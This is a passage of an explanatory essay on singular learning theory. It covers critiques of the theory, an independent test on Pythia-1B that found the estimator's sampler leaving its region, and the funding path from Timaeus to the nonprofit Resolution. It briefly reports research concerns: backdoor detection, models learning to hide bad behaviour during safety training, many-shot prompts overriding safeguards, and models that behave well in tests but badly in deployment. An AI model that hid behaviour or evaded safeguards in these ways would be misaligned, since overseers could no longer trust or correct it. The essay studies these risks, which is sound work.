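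In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, Dmitry Vaintrob accepts that the theorem holds once n is large enough. He objects that in a model with many parameters the error at finite n could be enormous, perhaps exponential in the number of parameters, and that the theorem needs the singularity to be exact. For example, if K(w) = w⁴ + 0.0001w², the true coefficient is ½, because the second term dominates close to zero. But until n reaches about 100 million, the posterior behaves as if the coefficient were ¼. The theorem's limiting value is therefore wrong for any data set of ordinary size, though an estimate made at the actual sample size could still be informative.

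A recent result partly answers the complaint that λ matters only to Bayesians. In *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models*, Muta and Imaizumi (2026) note that only experiments had supported the link between the local learning coefficient and generalization. They prove two inequalities that do not involve a posterior. One is that the rank of the Hessian at a local minimum is at most 2λ. Suitable coordinates split the loss into one square for each curved direction, plus a remainder in the other directions. Each square adds ½ to λ, and the remainder cannot reduce λ.

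Their second inequality concerns the covering number, which is how many functions it takes to have one within a distance τ of every function in a set. Statisticians use it to bound the gap between training and test error. For the functions near a best parameter, the covering number is at most

(1 + C/(τ − ρ))^(2λ),

where C and ρ are positive constants and τ is larger than ρ. Classical bounds usually have the number of parameters in the exponent. If C/(τ − ρ) is 9 and λ is 5, the bound is 10¹⁰, whereas an exponent of 200 would give 10²⁰⁰. But the theorem gives no control at distances below ρ and assumes that the model contains the best possible predictor. It also leaves Murfet's second question alone, since it does not show that λ is small for networks trained on natural data.

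### A place among the theories of deep learning

During the exchange with Skalse, Murfet remarked that deep learning theorists had barely heard of singular learning theory. By 2026 they knew of it. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) argues that a "mechanics" of learning is emerging from five lines of work: solvable models, limits such as infinite width, simple empirical laws, theories of training settings, and behaviour that many kinds of network share. Singular learning theory appears later in the paper, with developmental interpretability, in a list of other approaches that includes statistics, information theory and neuroscience. The 14 authors think researchers in singular learning theory are pursuing the same goal with different tools, and see room for the two groups to share tools.

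Simon and colleagues also write that the approach "grew out of the mechanistic interpretability community". That is reasonable for the research programme of 2023, which addressed questions from interpretability, but wrong for the theory itself, which Watanabe developed from work on layered networks and wavelets in the 1990s. They credit the framework to Watanabe but cite only his 2009 book, so a reader could easily mistake a theory from 1998 for an offshoot of recent AI research.

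The five lines of work mostly concern gradient descent, and some yield numerical predictions that researchers can check on real networks. For example, when each training step uses the full data set and a step size η, the largest curvature of the loss typically rises to about 2/η and stays there. Singular learning theory has few such predictions about training.

The same redundancies affect the Bayesian posterior and gradient descent differently. In the linear network f(x) = abx with a true slope of 1, the posterior spreads along the whole curve ab = 1, as far as the prior allows. Gradient descent with very small steps keeps a² − b² constant, one of several conservation laws that Simon and colleagues trace to symmetries among the parameters. If training starts at a = 1 and b = 0, it must therefore end near a = 1.27 and b = 0.79. Random mini-batches weaken the law only slightly, so this kind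 of training still makes little use of the freedom to move along the curve.

Levine, writing for mathematicians in September 2026, considers the theory precise for Bayesian prediction. He says a central open question is whether the theory also predicts which solution gradient descent selects.

In 2025, AISTATS accepted the paper on the LLC estimator and ICLR accepted the work on refined LLCs. In 2026, ICLR accepted Baker and colleagues' paper on susceptibilities, and ICML accepted the clustering study by Gordon and colleagues and the patterning paper. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published the study of stages in transformers, and later a paper by Einar Urdshals and colleagues that connects the LLC to how far a model can be compressed. These acceptances show that referees took the work seriously, but they are weaker evidence that the field has adopted it, because Murfet is an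 author of all of these papers. Separately, the algebraic geometers Vahid Shahverdi, Giovanni Luca Marchetti and Kathlén Kohn had a paper on singular polynomial networks accepted at ICLR in 2026.

### An independent test on Pythia-1B

In November 2026, Ethan Ji, Wei Wang and Yizhou Sun of the University of California, Los Angeles, published the most thorough outside test so far, *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*. They asked whether the parts of a network that matter most for a task also have the parameters that the task constrains most tightly. If so, researchers could watch the geometry during training to see when and where a mechanism forms.

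They used Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters whose developers released 154 checkpoints from its training. The task was to close nested brackets of four types. Pythia-1B's final accuracy is only 59.5%, but in most of its errors it predicts an opening bracket, which is usually also legal. Among the four closing brackets, it ranks the right one first 86% of the time.

The model has 144 components: eight attention heads and one feed-forward block in each of 16 layers. Ji, Wang and Sun first identified a circuit of 26 components without using any geometry. The earliest components encode the tokens, and later ones track which brackets are open, determine which type must close next, and write the answer. To check this account, the researchers removed the directions in which the circuit stores the open brackets. Accuracy fell from 61.4% to 14.8%, while removing random directions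 hardly changed it.

They then measured each component's causal effect at every checkpoint by setting its output to zero and recording how far the model's predictions moved. They measured its geometry with the Fisher trace, the sum of the curvatures over all the component's parameters. They correlated the changes in the two measures from one checkpoint to the next, after controlling for the model's loss, the size of its weights and the training step. The median correlation over the 144 components was 0.51, and the correlation was positive for 97% of them.

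That looks like good news for the theory until one compares each component's geometry with the median causal effect across the whole model:

| Geometric measure | Correlation with the component's own effect | Correlation with the model-wide median effect |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher trace | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Count of constrained directions | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| Sensitivity to rescaling the output | 0.97 | 0.12 |

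The Fisher trace follows a model-wide trend and gives little information about what each component is doing. The third measure is specific to its component, but it is nearly the same as the causal effect. This is because it measures how much the predictions change when the component's output is scaled slightly, and setting the output to zero is an extreme case of scaling.

Of the three measures, the count of constrained directions is the closest to a learning coefficient. It is specific to its component, but its correlation is only 0.09 for the 26 circuit components, where it would be most useful, compared with 0.47 for the other 118. Ji, Wang and Sun explain this with a model whose output has mean sθ, where the trained value of θ is 1. The learning coefficient is ½ for every non-zero s, but setting θ to zero has an effect of s²/2, which can be tiny or huge depending on s. A circuit component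 can become more important by acting more strongly along directions that the task already constrains, which does not change the count.

### Samplers that leave the neighbourhood

The LLC estimator is supposed to sample parameters close to the trained ones. Ji, Wang and Sun tested this on five components and on the full model, at four checkpoints, using the localization strength from Timaeus's software library. After 160 steps, the weights had typically moved by 3 to 7 times their usual size, depending on the step size. None of the sampling chains ended in the region where the model's predictions stay roughly the same.

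The cause is the noise added at each step. With a step size of 0.00001, it accumulates to about 0.04 per weight over 160 steps, roughly three times the size of a typical weight. The pull towards the trained parameters had a strength of 100, but it would have to be about 700,000 to hold the weights close enough. A pull that strong would outweigh the loss, so the samples would contain almost no information about the network.

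With the smaller step size, nearly all the estimates were negative, which is impossible for a learning coefficient. Pythia's developers trained it on general text, so its parameters are not at a minimum of the bracket loss, and the sampler found parameters that did better on brackets. Ji, Wang and Sun avoided both problems in their main measurements by replacing the loss with the distance from the model's own predictions, which is smallest at the trained parameters by definition, and by keeping only samples inside an explicit region.

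Researchers who use the estimator tune it, and they would know from a negative estimate that something is wrong. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025), by Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, describes the usual procedure of trying many settings and looking for a range in which the estimate does not depend on the step size. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) describes a similar check, in which the sampled loss should rise and then level off, but leaves the robustness of this procedure to future work. A stable loss does not prove that the sampler stayed near its starting point, since the loss can also level off far from that point.

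Other studies confirm that the settings matter. Hitchcock and Hoogland found that above a certain step size, their best sampler breaks down and gives estimates orders of magnitude above d/2, the largest value that theory allows. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) studies networks that start to generalize long after they have fitted their training data. Its estimates for the same trained model varied systematically with the strength of the pull, which makes it hard to compare estimates with theoretical values. Estimates from different experiments are comparable only if the settings are identical, but the settings often differ. In *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025), the step size varies by a factor of 300 between experiments.

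### Does the estimate add anything to curvature?

If the loss near the trained parameters were exactly quadratic, the estimator would only be a compute-heavy way to summarize the Hessian. Ji, Wang and Sun tested this by calculating each estimate twice from the same samples, once with the real loss and once with its quadratic approximation. When they moved each weight by about 2.5% of its typical size, the two losses differed by a median of 0.04%. At the final checkpoint, ranking the 144 components by the estimate gave almost the same order as ranking them by the Fisher trace, with a correlation of 0.997.

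These figures are less damaging than they look, because any smooth function is nearly quadratic in a small enough region, and the authors chose a small one so that the predictions would not change. They also measured the 0.997 at a setting where their own formula makes the estimate almost proportional to the Fisher trace. Larger movements did reveal more than curvature. In some feed-forward blocks the estimate exceeded its quadratic version by 30% or more, but by then the samples had left the region, so the excess was not local. In this model, then, the estimator's reliable local measurements were mostly of curvature.

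Another finding is harder to reconcile with the theory, under which the estimate should settle at λ as the loss gets more weight in the sampling. In Pythia-1B, the quadratic part of the estimate kept growing, about fourfold for every tenfold increase in that weight, because the curvatures form a continuous range with no gap between constrained and free directions. Ji, Wang and Sun found no definite number of constrained directions at the scales they could measure.

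They did find some structure beyond curvature in pairs of components. For pairs in the circuit, a measure of how one component changes the network's response to the other correlated at about 0.15 with the extra effect of removing both, compared with about 0.05 for other pairs. The effect was small but recurred on three independent batches of data. Over training, the badly localized sampler's estimates rose along with the model's ability to represent the distance to the last open bracket, with a correlation of 0.46, which none of the local measures matched. But changes in its estimates between neighbouring checkpoints were almost unrelated to changes in that ability (0.02), so it could not have shown when the ability formed.

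The test covers one model and one artificial task. At the final checkpoint, the correlation between the estimate and causal effect was 0.64 on that task and 0.16 on brackets in natural text, although the natural-text sample had only 177 closing brackets. When the researchers perturbed all weights by the same absolute amount instead of in proportion to their size, the two correlations rose to 0.86 and 0.56. These estimates therefore depend on the choice of coordinates, which the true learning coefficient does not.

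## From Timaeus to Resolution, the funding of the alignment work

Alignment work on singular learning theory began with small grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) lists a $20,000 grant from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, to the organizers of the Berkeley summit. Roughly 40 people attended in person and another 140 or so took part online. The grant came to about $500 per in-person attendee, and the organizers had planned nine days at an inn, according to *Singularities against the Singularity*, so it probably did not cover the whole cost.

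That summer the organizers applied to Manifund, a charity that gives budgets to individual "regrantors", who can fund projects without going through a committee. They wanted six months to find out whether developmental interpretability was viable, and they had no other funding yet. They also planned to assess, in confidence, whether the work could speed up AI capabilities. If the six months went well, they expected the programme to become one of the main branches of technical alignment research within a few years.

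In August 2023 they received a grant of about $143,000. Timaeus names Evan Hubinger, Ryan Kidd, Rachel Weinberg and Marcus Abramovitch as the main regrantors. Hubinger had mentored Hoogland and also advised Timaeus. The grant was larger than Watanabe's three early grants combined, although Watanabe also had a university salary.

### Who paid for Timaeus

The $2 million figure comes from Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026). The other later amounts come from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) and *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), Good Ventures' *Timaeus* (2025), and Timaeus' *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp*.

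| Date | Source of the money | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Manifund regrantors | $143,000 |
| Late 2023 | Tallinn, through the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightspeed Grants | $455,400 |
| 2024 | Manifund regrantors and donors | $80,680 |
| 2024 | Tallinn, through the Survival and Flourishing Fund | $343,000 |
| January 2025 | Open Philanthropy (two grants) | $1,557,000 |
| 2025 | Open Philanthropy | about $2,000,000 |
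| 2025 | Tallinn, through the Survival and Flourishing Fund | $276,000 |

Of the last amount, $206,000 was a pledge to match gifts from other donors. If they claimed all of it, the table adds up to about $4.9 million, of which Tallinn and Open Philanthropy supplied 95%. (Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, renamed itself Coefficient Giving in late 2025.)

The table leaves out some funders because the amounts they gave are not public. In 2024 Timaeus reported $800,000 in funding since October 2023, and named the Long-Term Future Fund and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund as funders, in addition to Manifund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. If that total includes the 2023 grants in the table, the first two funds together gave about $200,000. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, also made grants to Timaeus. Liam Carroll,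 who wrote the 2023 explanatory posts, appears to have received a separate $50,900 from Lightspeed for developmental interpretability.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund asks a few evaluators how much they would value each additional dollar given to each applicant. An algorithm then divides the money by taking the evaluators in turn. The method favours projects that at least one evaluator is excited about over projects that everyone mildly likes. This probably helped Timaeus, because few people who assess AI safety grants could check the mathematics.

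Adam Gleave, who runs the research nonprofit FAR.AI, supported Timaeus's 2024 appeal on Manifund. He was impressed by how quickly the group had built a team and produced research, but said he did not understand singular learning theory well enough to judge whether the approach would work. He was also sceptical of elegant theories of this kind, because he had seen others, such as the neural tangent kernel, explain little. If the theory turned out to be a dead end, he expected Timaeus to recognize this and move on. Gleave disclosed that he advised Timaeus informally and that Hoogland worked in FAR.AI's shared offices.

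### The appeal of 2024 and what came of it

Timaeus had the equivalent of 6.5 full-time staff in 2024 and enough money to last until the end of the year. It asked for $670,000 to pay for eight months of work applying the local learning coefficient to immediate safety problems. Three-quarters of the budget was for staff, and $55,000 was for compute. Donors gave $80,680, or 12% of the request.

The appeal described four projects. In August 2026, Hoogland reported what had become of them:

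- The first was a safety evaluation based on how a model computes its answers, not only on the answers. The researchers worked on it with AISI but did not publish it, partly because others had developed some of the same ideas. Some of the rest went into the paper by Urdshals and colleagues on compression.
- The second was a detector for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input sets off. Timaeus did not build one. Someone outside the group successfully used a closely related method for this purpose.
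- The third concerned the worry that safety training might teach a model to hide a bad behaviour because hiding it is a simpler change than removing it. This led to the position paper *You Are What You Eat* and to the work on patterning.
- The fourth was a study of how a long series of examples in a prompt can override a model's safeguards. Timaeus did not carry it out, though it later studied related questions.

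Hoogland attributes the changes to the funding shortfall and to shifting research priorities. The priorities probably mattered more, since Timaeus received several times the $670,000 in 2025. None of the four projects has yet produced a safety tool that AI companies are known to use, so later funders were still mainly supporting research that might lead to one.

Open Philanthropy's first grants arrived in January 2025, around the time Murfet gave up his tenured post to join Timaeus, and presumably made the move easier. Timaeus also advertised full-time jobs that year, paying $70,000 to $140,000.

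A year later, in January 2026, Timaeus was in a less secure position. It was offering contracts at $50 to $100 an hour, funded by grants that lasted six months to a year, and could not promise anything longer until it raised more money. It was recruiting for research that used susceptibilities to find structure in language models of up to 20 billion parameters, and for research that used patterning to control which structures form. An early goal of the patterning work was to stop reward models, which score answers during training, from favouring an answer because of its formatting.

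### Sequent becomes Resolution

On 10 June 2026, researchers from Timaeus and AISI's alignment team announced a new nonprofit called Sequent. They then discovered that a friend and former colleague had launched a company of the same name about a month earlier, and two weeks after the announcement they renamed the nonprofit Resolution. They say the name refers both to a method of generating proofs in logic and to Hironaka's resolution of singularities.

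Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, leads the organization. He had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, where he helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback. Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau also came from AISI, where the alignment team had run a £30 million research fund. The other four members of the founding team, Murfet, Hoogland, van Wingerden and Marco Cozzi, came from Timaeus. The team planned to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years, many of them in Berkeley.

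The founders think that superintelligent AI could arrive within a few years. Resolution argues in its launch statement that AI companies mostly fix alignment problems after they appear, with methods that work but give little warning of when they will fail. A model might behave well in every controlled test and still behave badly on long tasks in the outside world. Before anyone trains such a system, the founders want reasons to expect that good behaviour will carry over.

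They hope to find two kinds of reasons. The first is a better scientific understanding of deep learning, which singular learning theory is meant to help provide. The second is an asymptotic guarantee, a theorem stating that a training method makes unsafe behaviour sufficiently unlikely if training is long enough and uses enough data. Such theorems exist for some reinforcement learning algorithms but not for neural networks, and Resolution does not expect to change that. It plans to prove them under simplifying assumptions about training, and then to bring real training as close to those assumptions as it can.

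Like Watanabe's free energy formula, these guarantees would not let an engineer determine how much data is enough. The founders accept that their theorems will describe simplified cases, and want to check each theorem by experiment.

The founders give several reasons for doing this in one large organization. Small theory groups have not managed to change how companies train their largest models. Researchers who share a building can exchange ideas far more often than separate groups that meet twice a year. A large organization can also afford the security that AI companies may require before they give outsiders access to their strongest models. Donors also find a large organization easier to fund. The founders decided against joining an AI company because they might find only evidence that alignment is hard. In that case, they wrote, "We might need to yell", which is easier to do from outside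 a company.

The founders also expect AI to do much of the work. By mid-2026 AI models could run experiments and had begun to solve research problems in mathematics, for example by disproving the Erdős unit distance conjecture. This could help singular learning theory in particular, which still lacks exact learning coefficients for most networks. But the founders think choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and that AI models do not yet have the judgement of the best researchers.

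### Knobs and settings

In the same statement, the founders acknowledge that the work on singular learning theory "cannot itself provide the full picture". They expect to use it to find the points in training where an intervention would most change a model's behaviour. The theory cannot determine which intervention to make, because that depends on how the model should behave.

With the simulated mouse, for example, the learning coefficient can help explain why training might stop at the corner policy, but someone still has to decide to reward finding the cheese. Choosing what to reward is easy on a small grid but much harder when an AI system writes a long proof or runs a company, because people may be unable to tell whether it has done well.

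Scalable oversight, Irving's field, addresses this second problem by using AI to help people supervise AI that is more capable than they are. In debate, one of its methods, two AI systems argue for different answers and a judge picks the winner. Its proponents hope that honest arguments have an advantage, so that training on the judge's decisions rewards honesty.

This plan also depends on a theory of learning. A mathematician might prove that the best strategy in a debate is honest, but gradient descent may never find that strategy. It could instead find a rule of thumb that wins most debates but fails on unusual questions. The founders therefore want learning theory to predict which strategies training can reach. If both fields make partial progress, each could fill gaps left by the other.

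The division of labour is sensible, but most of the evidence that singular learning theory can supply the knobs comes from small models, as in Wang and Murfet's work on patterning. The founders credit Timaeus with connecting theory to practical applications at the billion-parameter scale, and Timaeus reported around the start of 2025 that it could run its estimates on models that large. But Ji, Wang and Sun later found sampling problems in Pythia-1B, so estimates at that scale are not necessarily reliable.

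### The $160 million grant

Coefficient Giving agreed to give the new organization $160 million. Resolution says this consists of a base of $108 million and a further $52 million that depends on how well hiring goes and how much compute the work needs. The base includes a small budget for grants to other groups. The funding was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation. Coefficient Giving is the only funder for now, but Resolution hopes to raise larger sums from several sources once it has shown that partly automated research works.

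The base alone falls within the founders' first target of $100 million to $150 million. The full amount is about 33 times the total in the table of grants to Timaeus. It will pay for AI models to assist with research, salaries well above the usual level for nonprofits, and small and medium-sized experiments, but not for training large models.

Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026), an appeal for donations, calls this grant Coefficient Giving's largest for AI safety and presents Manifund's own early grant to Timaeus as a great success. It values that early grant as if it were an investment in a startup. Timaeus raised about $600,000 in 2023, and Manifund credits it with 20% of Resolution's $160 million, or $32 million. That is a 53-fold return, which would make Manifund's original $143,000 worth $7.6 million.

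The 20% is a guess. At 5% the return would be 13-fold, and at 50%, roughly Timaeus's share of the founding team, it would be 133-fold. More importantly, the calculation measures success by how much another donor gave later, so it cannot show whether the research made AI safer. There is better evidence for the more modest claim that the first grant sped up the group's start. Hoogland told Manifund that the group began months earlier than it would have without the grant.

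### The theory's place in the new organization

Singular learning theory was all that Timaeus worked on at first. At Resolution it is one part of a programme in learning theory, which also includes other theories of deep learning and computational mechanics, the study of how systems store the information they need for prediction. Learning theory is in turn one of five areas that the founders listed at the launch:

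- scalable oversight
- learning theory
- heuristic arguments, which estimate what a network will do, including how likely rare failures are, without a full proof
- game theory
- personas, the relatively few patterns that seem to account for much of a model's behaviour.

The list is provisional because the final choice depends on which research directors join. Each director will have considerable freedom over research and hiring and will report to Irving. The published terms of the grant do not divide the money between areas, so they do not show how much of the $160 million will go to singular learning theory.

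Timaeus started as a project under Ashgro, a charity that handled its money, and by 2025 had its own corporation, Timaeus Research Inc. In his August 2026 report, Hoogland wrote that Timaeus had merged into Resolution. Its researchers continue their work there, and Murfet is one of Resolution's senior scientific leaders.

The merger may make it harder for newcomers to enter the field. Resolution plans to hire experienced people and does not currently intend to train researchers who need a lot of mentoring. The founders recognize that this could reduce opportunities for younger researchers, and that they may draw experienced people away from other new groups. They say they want to support organizations that train people, and may later give those organizations grants.

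### Reactions in 2026

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, welcomed the launch on 15 June in issue 461 of his newsletter, *Import AI*. He argues that today's alignment methods are roughly adequate while people can observe failures and correct them, but thinks better methods will be necessary once AI systems start to build their own successors. He also valued the organization's independence, which would let it raise the alarm if an AI company did something dangerous. His support is notable because Anthropic is one of the companies that Resolution criticizes, but he endorsed the organization and its range of projects without assessing singular learning theory.

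A reader on LessWrong called the plan one of the few remaining ways to succeed at alignment, but wanted more research into what a very powerful AI system should be aligned to. This is similar to the founders' question about settings.

Some of the clearest reservations came from researchers who joined Resolution. Later in 2026, it added a team for agent foundations, the search for a general theory of minds that pursue goals. One of the team's five members is Scott Garrabrant, whose work Murfet had once thought far removed from statistical learning. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen writes that most technical safety research, including his own team's, is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon. He generally considers it a higher priority to delay or stop the race to build it.

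Gillen had also worried that automating alignment research would help make AI more capable in general, leaving less time to solve alignment. His best guess is that Resolution will only use AI's existing abilities and avoid research that might improve them. The team joined partly to see whether AI could speed up its work, but Gillen wrote that it did not want joining to count as an endorsement of everything else at Resolution.
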